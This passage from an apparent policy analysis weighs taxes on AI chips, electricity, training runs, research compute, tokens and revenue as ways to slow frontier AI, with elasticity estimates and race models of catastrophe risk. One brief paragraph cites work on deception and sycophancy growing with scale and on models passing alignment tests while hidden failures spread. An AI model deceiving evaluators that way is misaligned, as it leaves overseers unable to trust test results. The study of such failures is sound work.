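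Much of the 2026 debate has been about who gains and loses from AI rather than whether it could cause a catastrophe. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) presents proposals to tax tokens and data centres' energy as ways to spread the wealth of the AI boom. Ramzanali's reasons in *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026) include raising revenue, discouraging layoffs, making data centres pay for the costs they impose on communities and checking the power of AI companies, and the summary of those reasons does not mention catastrophic risk.

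Korinek and Lockwood say in a footnote that they leave existential risk and other externalities out of their analysis. They advise exempting AI development from compute taxes because they want the least damaging way to raise money. Calero, who wants to slow AI progress, would tax development but not customers' use.

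## What a charge can reach, from chips to tokens

Even economists who oppose taxing inputs accept a charge on an input that harms outsiders. In AI, the quantities a government can most easily measure, such as chips and electricity, are only loosely connected to danger, because the research that might produce a dangerous capability runs on the same machines as everything else. The table compares six possible tax bases.

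| Tax base | Who pays | How officials would meter it | Risk it tracks | Harmless activity it also hits | Main ways to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Buyers, importers or exporters | Sales and customs records | Total capacity for AI | Science, ordinary business use | Buy foreign chips, keep old ones |
| Data-centre electricity | Data-centre operators | Utility meters | Strain on the grid | Email, banking, video | Move elsewhere |
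| Single training runs | Developers | Operations in each run | Size of the finished model | Large but safe models | Shift compute into experiments |
| Total research compute | Developers | Company records, checked against total use | Speed of progress | Safety research | Label research as customer service |
| Tokens | Sellers, then customers through prices | Bills and usage logs | How widely people use AI | Translation, tutoring | Run a downloaded model |
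| Revenue | AI companies | Company accounts | Commercial success | Any paid AI product | Move income into other products |

### Chips

A tax on chips is the simplest to collect, because the supplier can add it to the price of each chip. Ramzanali lists two versions, a tax on computer equipment and a tariff or export fee on AI chips. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and runs for four years, or about 35,000 hours. A 10% tax adds $3,000, or less than 9 cents an hour. The buyer pays the tax before using the chip, so it discourages buying more chips but gives owners no reason to use existing ones less or differently.

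A uniform charge on every chip in use would raise most of its revenue from people who aren't doing frontier research. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* attributes 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute to OpenAI, about half of it for research, so roughly 5 to 8% of the charge's revenue would have come from OpenAI's research.

If the rate rose with the number of chips a company had, officials would also have to count the chips each company uses rather than those it owns. SpaceX, which develops its own models, rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. If officials counted only ownership, SpaceX would pay the high rate on chips its rivals use for research, and a developer that rented all its chips would be counted as having none.

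### Data-centre electricity

Virginia has taxed data centres' electricity use since 1 July 2026. Faivre and Cen describe the tax as apparently the first of its kind in America. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), operators pay 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour until the end of June 2028. Utilities add the tax to operators' bills. Operators that generate their own power also owe the tax, and must report their use and pay the state directly.

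An electricity tax applies whatever the computers are doing, so a data centre that stores hospital records owes as much per kilowatt-hour as one that trains a frontier model. Calero objects to bans on new data centres for a similar reason, since they would also hit systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and poses little risk. The tax per operation also falls as chips become more efficient. If a new chip does twice as many operations with the same power, the tax on each one halves, though the research may be no safer.

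Virginia's rate is low for a frontier developer. If OpenAI had run its entire fleet, which drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, in Virginia for a year, it would have owed about $183 million. That is roughly 1% of OpenAI's 2025 compute budget, which Epoch AI puts at about a third of the $50 billion OpenAI has committed for 2026.

The state's regulator received about $26 million from the tax for July and August, instead of the $100 million it had expected, according to *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly* (Scott, 2026). At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is the tax on 2.4 billion kilowatt-hours rather than 9 billion. *Spanberger's new data center energy consumption tax nets $25 million* (Kutner, 2026) reports that officials were still "optimistic" about raising $600 million a year, so they may expect some of the money to arrive late.

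The law also weakens the tax as the industry grows. Virginia keeps at most $600 million a year and, after administrative costs, refunds the rest in proportion to what each operator paid. Data centres reach that limit when they use about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If they used 110 billion, they would pay $1.2 billion and get about half back, cutting the net rate to about 0.55 cents per kilowatt-hour. A tax designed to restrain data centres would keep the rate constant or raise it as electricity use grew.

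Virginia's legislators mainly wanted revenue. Wingfield (2026) explains in *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* that they considered ending a sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment, but kept it and taxed electricity instead. BDO's *Virginia Enacts Unprecedented Electricity Consumption Tax on Data Centers* cites a state estimate that the exemption saved data centres $1.9 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, more than three times the new tax's maximum revenue. Virginia therefore still encourages companies to install chips there.

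Spending the revenue may strengthen that encouragement. The tax helps lower health insurance costs for 200,000 Virginians. Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, warns that this could give the state a stake in seeing more data centres built. A legislative committee is studying other ways to raise money from the industry and must report by 15 December 2026.

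Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a federal excise tax on data centres' energy use in a *Time* op-ed in May 2026, along with a wealth tax and a corporate minimum tax. She wants to spend the money on health care, jobs and education. Roll Call did not give a rate for the energy tax, and in late June it reported that AI bills had little momentum in Congress.

Ohio's data-centre tariff, which Faivre and Cen describe, targets a specific harm more closely. It makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. A centre that reserved 100 megawatts and drew 50 would still pay for 85, leaving other customers with less of the unused capacity to cover. The tariff protects households from the cost of speculative projects but does not affect what the AI in the data centres can do.

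### Single training runs

A charge on very large training runs would spare almost everyone outside the frontier. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a safety law, already sets a threshold for such runs. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training reinforces the better ones, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by treating the last stages of training as a separate project.

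Denain and Wu use a formula that converts operations into money:

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second, and utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves in practice. The Nvidia H800 chip has an assumed peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 112 million chip-hours and costs about $225 million. At 15% utilisation, the same run takes 187 million chip-hours and costs about $374 million. A charge per operation would be the same in both cases, but a charge per chip-hour would cost the less efficient developer two-thirds more.

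The larger problem is that final training runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. Epoch AI calculated that share by combining press reports of OpenAI's compute expenses with its own estimates of the cost of training the models OpenAI released from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. A 10% charge on those final runs would have come to $50 million, or 1% of research compute spending, and would not have covered the experiments that led to them.

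Restricting large runs would still slow some discoveries. Calero notes that certain methods work only at scale. Training a model as small as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to reason would have achieved little, however many experiments researchers ran. A high threshold also avoids a problem that Faivre and Cen raise about taxing training in general. Companies might stop adapting existing models to their own needs, even where that would improve a product.

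### Total research compute

A charge on everything a developer spends on research would also cover experiments, failed runs and synthetic data. Of the six bases, it follows the pace of frontier progress most closely. It also falls more heavily on pioneers than on imitators. Denain and Wu reason that companies behind the frontier can learn what works from the leaders and skip much of the experimentation. Suppose two companies each spend $500 million on a final run. If the run takes 10% of the first company's research compute and 23% of the second's, the first has a tax base of $5 billion and the second has one of about $2.2 billion. The evidence for this pattern is mixed, since MiniMax fits it but Z.ai does not.

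Measuring research compute is harder than measuring a single run, because a company spreads it over thousands of jobs and has a reason to classify some of them as other work. Under the hypothetical schedule described earlier, the first billion chip-hours are free and the rate then rises steadily by 5 cents for each further billion. A developer that uses 6 billion chip-hours for research owes $625 million. If it records 1 billion of those hours as customer service, the charge falls by $225 million to $400 million.

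Officials could look for the missing billion chip-hours by comparing the developer's customer traffic with the compute it claims to use for serving customers. If the developer uses 4 billion chip-hours for this but claims 5 billion, it will seem to need 25% more compute per token sold than it does. Officials could detect the false claim this way only if they knew the developer's true efficiency to within 25%, and efficiency varies with the model, the chips and the length of customers' requests.

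Cloud companies could supply better evidence. The largest already record how much compute each customer uses and whether it goes to early training or inference, as Irwin, Wu and Barez note in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026). But this distinction doesn't match the one between research and customer service. In reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time generating text, so its chip use can look a lot like that of a model answering customers. Inference also serves research when a developer's staff ask a finished model to write code for the next one.

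Calero instead suggests a rule based on purpose. It would count computing as research if the company controls it or pays another company for it, and if the results benefit research in some way. The rule would cover AI systems that help build their successors, even though those systems run as inference. Using a model for the company's own bookkeeping would presumably not count, although Calero regards such internal uses as unclear. Customer conversations that the developer later uses for training are even harder to classify, because the same computation serves both the customer and research.

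The rule also depends on records the developer keeps. Developers track their compute carefully because it is scarce, and auditors could start from those figures. Arithmetic operations, the unit Calero prefers, are harder to manipulate than spending or chip-hours. The government would also have to count the compute of related companies together, so that developers couldn't avoid the rule by splitting up.

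### Tokens

Irwin and colleagues would set a token tax as a percentage of the customer's bill. The government in the customer's country would receive the money wherever the model ran, so countries without their own AI companies could share in the gains.

A token tax applies at the point of sale, so it hardly reaches research. Suppose a developer sells $8 billion of tokens a year and spends $6 billion on research compute. A 2% token tax costs it $160 million. If it doubles its research compute while its sales stay the same, it still owes $160 million. If it stops selling its best model and uses it only to speed up its own research, it owes nothing on that model, though this use may be the most dangerous.

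A token tax has some indirect effect on research. Customers' payments help fund the next model, so a tax that reduces sales leaves the developer with less to spend. Calero acknowledges this connection but considers it a poor way to control capabilities. Some serious harm also happens during deployment, when criminals use models that are already on sale. But the tax rate is the same for a cyberattack as for a translation. A 2% tax adds $20 to an attack that costs $1,000 in tokens, and an attacker who runs a downloaded model pays no tax.

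Different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and the number also varies between languages. A fixed charge per token could therefore cost a Greek speaker more than an English speaker for the same request. Irwin and colleagues would set separate rates for different groups of models and languages.

Irwin and colleagues also expect developers to cheat. A developer could bill a customer for 1,000 tokens and report 800 to the tax authority, since the same text can be validly split into tokens in several ways. Outsiders also cannot count the hidden reasoning that many models generate before they answer. They would ask the cloud company that runs the model to check the developer's figures against its own logs. If the check failed, the developer would pay a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would examine how the model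 generated its output.

Irwin and colleagues rate the token tax highly for auditability, but they concede that nobody yet knows how to do the first two checks reliably. The remaining check is the most intrusive, and developers would resist it because it exposes trade secrets. A government that taxed only the amount on the customer's invoice could rely on ordinary sales-tax audits, but it would collect nothing from free services.

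Businesses that run downloaded models on their own chips issue no invoices to which a tax could apply. Irwin and colleagues suggest creating an international register of advanced chips and building hardware that could report how its owner uses it. People often recommend the tax for its simplicity, but both of these measures would be major undertakings.

Proponents of a token tax prefer tokens to arithmetic operations as a measure of the work that AI takes over from people. If a developer generates the same 1,000 tokens with half as many operations, a tax on operations halves while the token tax stays the same. Neither is a stable base for a tax meant to reduce catastrophic risk, because officials would have to keep raising the rate on compute as algorithms improved, and a token tax would not apply to AI research at all.

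Irwin and colleagues, following Korinek and Lockwood, want to tax only final consumers. A company that replaced its customer-support staff with AI would therefore pay no token tax, even though lost jobs and lost payroll taxes are the main reasons Irwin and colleagues give for having one. Any tokens a developer bought for research would also be exempt.

Calero tentatively proposes a different deployment tax to slow job losses, with higher rates for more capable models. It would spare cheap systems that mostly help people do their jobs. But officials would need a reliable way to rank models by capability, and if they set the rate too high, customers would switch to downloaded models.

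### Revenue

A revenue tax doesn't require counting tokens. It would also raise money from companies that a profit tax misses. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax, according to Ramzanali. AI revenue is harder to assess at a company such as Google, which sells AI as part of search, office software and cloud services, and could attribute the income to whichever product was untaxed. For taxes on AI profits, Faivre and Cen mention requiring companies to report their AI earnings separately or put their AI work in a dedicated subsidiary. Either rule would also help with a revenue tax.

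Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports on a bill in the House of Representatives that would charge major AI companies 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliated companies, whichever was higher. Those rates would apply while unemployment was 5% or less and would increase if it rose above that. The sponsors, Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee, would use the money to create jobs in areas such as construction and child care.

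A company with $10 billion in AI revenue would owe $300 million under the revenue option. It would owe more under the token option only if its tokens were worth more than $15 billion, which might happen if it gave many of them away. For most paid services, the bill would therefore work as a revenue tax, and a company could not escape it by under-reporting tokens. Unless the bill passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

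### Safety or revenue

Section 1428 of New York's RAISE Act instructs the Department of Financial Services to divide the full cost of administering the law among large frontier developers "in pro rata shares", according to the State Senate's copy of the state code. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must file a disclosure statement and pay its share before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

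The clause does not specify how the department will calculate the shares. If oversight cost $20 million a year and five developers split it equally, each would pay $4 million regardless of how much compute it used. A fee of that size would not slow anyone's research, but the fees could pay for staff to review developers' safety reports and investigate serious incidents.

Virginia's tax, Warren's proposal and the House bill are meant to raise revenue, though Warren and the House sponsors also want AI companies to pay for the disruption they cause. Irwin and colleagues want token taxes to limit economic harm, mostly by replacing lost tax revenue. Of these measures, only Calero's tax on research compute is designed to slow frontier research, and no legislature has enacted it. Ramzanali's list of 34 taxes covers data centres' water use, robotaxis and layoffs, but includes no tax specifically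 on training runs or research compute. The closest is a tax on cloud computing, which would apply equally to the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic rent for research and those that serve their customers.

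## How far a charge would slow scaling

A tax on research compute slows AI only if developers buy less compute when it costs more. Economists measure that response by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought falls when the price rises by 1%. If developers use 0.2% less compute, the elasticity is 0.2, and if they use 1.1% less, it is 1.1. (Economists usually write these figures with a minus sign.)

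There is no good estimate of this elasticity for frontier research. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest one, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where several companies sell access to the same open-source models. The paper measures how each model's daily sales shifted among those companies as their prices changed. In its preferred estimate, a company that charged 1% more sold 1.11% fewer tokens (standard error 0.22).

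That figure probably exaggerates the short-run response to a tax, because customers can avoid one seller's price increase by switching to another seller, but not if every seller pays the same tax. OpenRouter's software also chooses the seller for some customers, partly on price. The response could be larger over several years because, as Demirer and colleagues note, firms take time to decide how much AI to use. Token buyers may also behave quite differently from companies racing to build the next model.

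*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) examines whether companies that build on AI models use fewer tokens per request when the price rises. Two of its estimates put the elasticity at about 0.1, but in another, token use rises with price, and the paper then assumes no response. Because this evidence is weak, it makes sense to try both a low elasticity (0.2) and a higher one (1.1).

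### From a charge to a delay

Gan's model of competing developers includes a formula that converts a cut in research compute into a delay. It covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. To get from one to the other, a developer has to accumulate a fixed amount of research effort, however long that takes. This gives

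e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1)

Here T₀ is the length of the period at full speed, 18 months, and x₀ is the share of compute that goes to capability research at full speed, 50%. If the share changes to x, the period lasts T months. The exponent ε is 0.5, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research. Because total compute doubles every six months, the pace it can support doubles every twelve, and γ is ln 2/12.

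At full speed, e^(γT₀) is 2.83, so the bracket is 1.83. Cutting the research share from 50% to 25% multiplies this by the square root of 2, giving 2.59. Adding 1 gives 3.59, so T rises from 18 months to 22.1. Halving research compute therefore delays the developer by only about four months. If total compute were not growing, the same cut would raise T to 25.5 months. Growth shortens the delay because a slower developer does its later research with more chips.

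All of these inputs are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and chose the growth rate and ε. In a companion paper, Gan also tries values of 0.3 and 1 for ε, which would put arrival at 20.9 and 23.4 months. If the period lasted 36 months at full speed, halving research compute would add 5.4 months instead of 4.1.

The formula contains no tax, and Gan takes the growth of compute as given. To include a charge, suppose it cuts research compute by the same proportion throughout the period. If the charge is a fraction t of the price and the elasticity is E, developers use (1 + t)^(−E) times as much compute as they would without it. Halving compute then requires a charge of 2^(1/E) − 1 times the price. With an elasticity of 1.1, that is 88%. With an elasticity of 0.2, it is 3,100%, which would raise the price of a $2 chip-hour to $64.

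| Charge on research compute | Cut in compute, elasticity 0.2 | Delay | Cut in compute, elasticity 1.1 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 3 days | 10% | 18 days |
| 50% | 8% | 2 weeks | 36% | 2.6 months |
| 100% | 13% | 3.4 weeks | 53% | 4.5 months |

The 3,100% figure shows that the low elasticity cannot hold at every price. A developer that paid 32 times as much per unit of compute and used half as much would have a research bill 16 times as large. No developer could afford that for long, so it would have to cut back at a much lower charge. The higher elasticity is more plausible here, since after an 88% charge the developer would spend 94% of its old research budget, with nearly half of that going to the government.

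### Charges beside current spending

Anthropic took in $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*) and spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure (Epoch AI, *Data Insights*). A 10% charge on that spending would have cost about $1 billion, or 6% of revenue.

A 10% compute charge would have cut Anthropic's operating margin from 15% to about 9%, excluding stock-based pay and charitable charges, and a charge of roughly 26% would have eliminated it. The 10% charge is large relative to profit but small relative to the company's growth, since quarterly revenue had risen by $5.4 billion since the spring.

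A developer might recover some of the charge from customers. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of token prices, finds that a model that costs 10% more to train tends to sell for about 4% more. But competition limits what a developer can pass on. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models, along with contractual discounts, reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

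Investors' willingness to pay for growth also weakens the effect of a charge. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI privately projected a cash deficit of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030. A 10% charge on the $50 billion OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026 would add $5 billion to that year's costs. Investors who expect to finance a deficit of that size might well pay for the charge too, at least while they expect the company to dominate a huge market.

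Contracts weaken the early response further. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, most of it on compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the company expects another $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments beyond that total. According to Peterson, Reuters reported when the obligations stood at $518 billion that Anthropic would have to pay about 80% of them whether or not it used the capacity.

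Suppose a developer has agreed to pay $2 for a chip-hour even if the chip sits idle, and the government then charges 20 cents for each hour of use. Leaving the chip idle saves only the 20 cents, so the developer will run any job worth more than that per hour. Before signing a new contract, it would want the work to be worth at least $2.20 per hour. A charge would therefore mostly affect capacity that developers have not yet ordered, and could take years to have its full effect.

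Developers also want more compute than they can get. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026 and that even this would not meet demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply. Gan infers from Anthropic's filing that the company turns away some paying customers to keep compute for research, so an hour of compute used for research must be worth more to it than the revenue it gives up. If that hour of compute is worth $3 to the company and costs $2, a 20-cent charge won't change how the company uses it.

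When chips are scarce, the effect of a charge depends on whether it covers all compute or only research. Chipmakers already producing as much as they can would still sell every chip under a general charge, though perhaps at a lower price, so total compute would hardly change. A charge on research alone gives developers a reason to move chips from research to serving customers, which can slow research even if the number of chips stays the same.

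### Constant and rising charges

Using AI of a given quality keeps getting cheaper. In 2020, OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-3, and by early 2026 Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was at least as good and cost $0.10, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*. The price fell roughly threefold each year. For models as good as GPT-4, Demirer and colleagues found that prices fell a thousandfold in two years. These are prices to customers, but better chips and algorithms also make it cheaper to develop a given capability.

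Suppose the cost of developing a particular capability falls by two-thirds every year. A 100% charge doubles that cost, so a developer with a fixed budget has to wait 7.6 months longer to afford the project. The delay would be the same for each later capability. With a 10% charge, the delay would be one month. A constant percentage charge therefore delays progress by a fixed amount of time without changing its rate.

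The charge has to keep rising to make the curve less steep. Halving how fast the cost falls would require a charge of 73% after one year, 200% after two and 420% after three. Legislators would have to approve increases that large in advance or vote for them repeatedly.

Calero's progressive tax would do some of this automatically, because a developer that uses more compute pays a higher rate. The table uses the invented schedule from earlier, in which the rate rises by 5 cents for each billion chip-hours after the first. The developer's demand at the untaxed price of $2 quadruples every year, as Anthropic's compute spending has. The constant charge is 45 cents.

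| Research compute, billions of chip-hours | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 10 | 40 | 160 |
| Constant charge, elasticity 0.2 | 9.6 | 38 | 154 |
| Rising charge, elasticity 0.2 | 9.6 | 35 | 121 |
| Constant charge, elasticity 1.1 | 8.0 | 32 | 128 |
| Rising charge, elasticity 1.1 | 8.3 | 24 | 59 |

Under the constant charge, research compute still quadruples every year. With the rising charge and the higher elasticity, it grows 2.9-fold and then 2.5-fold. With the lower elasticity, it still grows more than threefold a year, even though the developer pays an extra $6 for its last chip-hour in the third year. A rising charge can slow growth, but how much depends on the elasticity, which nobody has measured.

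### When compute became scarce or expensive

Shortages offer some evidence of how developers respond. Memory was already holding back AI hardware in 2025, the year before the memory-chip shortage of 2026. According to an earlier edition of Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and the advanced packaging that joins the two.

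AI chip sales kept growing despite the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and because the newer chips were faster, the total computing power shipped doubled. Sales might have grown even faster without the shortage, but these figures show that scaling remained very rapid under a serious constraint on one component.

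Anthropic's purchases in the same quarter are closer to a test of price. The company bought compute at short notice even though, according to the filing, it "currently costs significantly more" than compute under long contracts. Its spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $5.56 billion in the second quarter to nearly $10 billion in the third. Part of the increase reflects the higher price, but Anthropic mainly responded by seeking more capacity, including dedicated infrastructure that it expects to be cheaper. These purchases can't be used to estimate the price elasticity of demand, because the same rise in demand increased both price and quantity.

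Chip rental prices have moved by more than a modest charge would move them. Citadel Securities' *Global Macro Strategy Elastic Expectations* cites prices inferred from trading on the prediction market Kalshi. By these prices, the cost of renting Nvidia's H100 chip fell 41% from a peak in May, then rose 20% from its June low. The newer B200 rented for about $6.17 an hour, more than in May, although token prices had fallen and inference had become more efficient. But a permanent charge would give developers more reason to change their plans than a temporary rise, which they can wait out.

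A chip tariff is more like a charge than a shortage is, since it raises the price and lets buyers decide how many chips they still want. But it raises the cost of compute by less than the tariff rate, because chips are only part of that cost. The $30,000 chip in the earlier example accounts for about 86 cents of a $2 chip-hour, so a 25% tariff would add 21 cents, or 11%. That would reduce the use of compute by about 2% at the low elasticity and 11% at the high one. A developer whose compute quadruples every year would make up even the larger cut in about a month.

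Actual trade measures are hard to interpret. The US government, for example, charges a fee on certain chip sales to China and also decides which chips Chinese companies may buy. A change in their purchases may therefore come mainly from the licensing rules rather than the fee.

Export controls may have affected how Chinese developers build models more than whether they build them. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* finds a 63-fold gap between American and Chinese training costs and traces it to mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each token. The price of computing did not differ significantly between the two countries. This is consistent with the theory that scarce chips pushed Chinese developers towards designs that use less compute, but it doesn't establish it, because the study did not test the effect of export controls and any company has reason to save compute.

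Faivre and Cen suggest that taxing compute may also lead companies to develop more efficient training and inference. There is already plenty of room for such gains. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Greater efficiency helps a government that wants to save electricity, but it offsets part of the effect of a charge meant to slow AI. If a charge made a developer use 20% less compute but also led it to methods that got 15% more research out of each chip-hour, its effective research compute would fall by only 8%. The developer would keep those methods if the government later repealed the charge, and rivals in countries without a charge could copy them.

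## Whether dearer compute makes developers safer

A charge on compute also makes safety research more expensive, because that research runs on the same chips as developers' other AI work. If developers respond by buying less compute, they will probably do less work on both capabilities and safety. The resulting AI could be safer or more dangerous, depending on which reduction has the larger effect on risk.

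### Safety and performance from the same chips

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, work out when a higher price helps. In their model, several developers compete for one prize. Each buys compute at a price r and divides it between performance (X_p) and safety (X_s). Its performance is

p = B × X_p^β

and the odds that it does not cause a disaster are

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

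A and B measure how productive the developer is, while α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute. θ measures the trade-off between safety and performance. If performance rises by 1% and safety compute stays the same, the odds of safety fall by about θ%. A negative θ would mean that more capable systems are easier to make safe. Jensen and colleagues suggest self-driving cars as a possible example, since few people would buy one that performed well but was unsafe.

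A developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of everyone's total performance. If nobody causes a disaster, the winner gets a prize worth 1. If anybody does, there is no prize and every developer loses d. With σ as the chance of avoiding a disaster, a developer's expected payoff is

u = σq − (1 − σ)d − r(X_s + X_p)

Each developer chooses the amounts of compute that are best for it, given what the others choose. Jensen and colleagues find that, when the developers are identical, a higher compute price makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

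Suppose, for example, that α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1. A developer then needs four times as much performance compute to double its performance. If θ is 1.5, it also needs eight times as much safety compute to keep its odds of safety unchanged, so expanding both kinds of compute at the same rate makes it more dangerous and shrinking both makes it safer. If θ is 0.5, it needs only twice as much safety compute, so expanding both makes it safer and shrinking both makes it more dangerous.

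If a developer multiplies both amounts of compute by c, its odds of safety change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). Halving both gives

θ = 1.5: 0.5^(0.5 − 0.75) = 1.19

θ = 0.5: 0.5^(0.5 − 0.25) = 0.84

The table starts from odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, that a developer avoids causing a disaster. With two developers, the chance that both avoid causing one starts at 64%.

| θ | Change in odds when compute halves | One developer avoids disaster (80% before) | Both avoid disaster (64% before) |
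|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −29% | 73.9% | 54.6% |
| 0.5 | −16% | 77.1% | 59.4% |
| 1 | None | 80.0% | 64.0% |
| 1.5 | +19% | 82.6% | 68.3% |
| 2 | +41% | 85.0% | 72.2% |

These figures assume that the developer keeps the same mix of work. In the model, a developer whose system has become safer gains less from further safety work, so it moves some compute to performance. This shift weakens the effect but does not reverse it.

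Halving compute would take a charge that roughly doubled its price, because developers in the model spend about the same total on compute whatever it costs. A modest charge would do little good or harm through this channel. A 10% charge that cut compute by 10%, as the higher elasticity in the previous section implies, would move the 80% chance to 80.4% if θ is 1.5 and to 79.6% if θ is 0.5.

Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer for many combinations of values, but did not prove the result. It held in every combination they tried, whether any developer could cause a disaster or only the winner could. They assume that nobody enters or leaves the race, and the result does not cover developers that pay different prices.

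If the charge exempts safety research, the threshold disappears and any positive θ is enough for some improvement in safety. Halving only performance compute raises the odds of safety by 19% when θ is 0.5 and by 68% when it is 1.5. In this model, whether a charge helps depends on the exemption over a wide range of θ, and the rate affects only the size of the effect. Officials would still have to stop developers from labelling capability research as safety work.

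### How safety effort scales

Some evidence suggests that θ could be low. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues, who found that language models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved with size in similar ways. But a chatbot's harmlessness is very different from the odds of avoiding a catastrophe, and the systems that worry people most are much more capable than the models of 2022.

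*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a way to measure something close to θ. It defines a burden for each kind of failure, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The burden is the effort a given method needs to keep that failure at a fixed level as models become more capable. If the burden grows faster than capability, its exponent is above 1 and developers build up what the paper calls alignment debt. The paper notes that existing findings conflict on whether alignment gets easier or harder with scale.

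In Jensen and colleagues' formula, the safety compute needed to keep the odds constant grows as performance to the power θ/α. More expensive compute makes developers safer only if this exponent exceeds 1/β, which is 2 when β is 0.5. An exponent above 1 is not enough, because performance grows more slowly than the compute used to achieve it. The safety compute needed can therefore grow faster than performance without growing faster than that compute.

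Tests on small models may also underestimate the exponent. If the effort needed at capability N is N + 0.01N², a researcher testing near N = 1 would measure an exponent of 1.01, meaning that effort grows almost in proportion to capability, but at N = 1,000 the exponent is 1.9. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* shows that this underestimate occurs whenever the effort is a sum of parts that grow at different rates. It also warns that a model can pass every alignment test while hidden failures become more common. Both problems could make θ look lower than it will be for the systems a charge is meant to slow.

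### A race that takes time

In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers make their choices once, so slowing down gives nobody more time to learn. In Gan's race model, three developers go through the takeoff period described in the previous section, and safety knowledge builds up month by month. Each month that a powerful model is in use adds some danger, as does each step up in capability. Safety research reduces both dangers. If 5% of compute goes to safety, a year of research cuts the later danger at any given capability by about 64%.

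Each of the three developers chooses how much of its compute goes to capability research. A developer that finishes sooner gets its profits earlier and is more likely to win a commercial prize, such as market leadership. With a one-year lead, its odds of beating a rival for the prize are 2.5 times as high. But a catastrophe at any one developer would wipe out the profits of all three.

Gan compares this race with a common rule that sets all three developers' research share at the level that would maximise their joint payoff. Racing developers put 50% of their compute into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they would put in 0.06%, which is close to a halt, take 69 months and face a 5.8% chance. If the rule could delay them by no more than a year, the best share would be 7.7% and the chance of catastrophe 47%.

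The 75% and the 18 months both come from the AI Futures Project's scenario. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing developers would use 50%. He presents the results as an illustration, not a forecast, and they are more useful for explaining why developers race than for predicting how dangerous the race will be.

### The prize and the shared danger

The developers go faster than the common rule would allow because they are competing for the prize and because each bears only a third of the harm its speed causes the three of them.

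In Gan's calibration, finishing a month earlier is worth 2.75% of a developer's expected payoff, of which 0.25 points come from earlier profits and 2.5 from a better chance at the prize. Because the developer counts only a third of the harm, it keeps speeding up until the harm to all three developers reaches about 8.3% for each month saved. Under a common rule, no developer gets ahead, so the prize gives them no reason to hurry. They would then accept another month of delay if it reduced the danger by just 0.25%.

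The table shows the results when only one of the forces operates. Gan also ran the model with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and the figures of about 8% and 10% follow from the percentages he reports for that case.

| What drives developers | Research share, 75% case | Chance of catastrophe, 75% case | Chance of catastrophe, 25% case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and shared danger | 50% | 75% | 25% |
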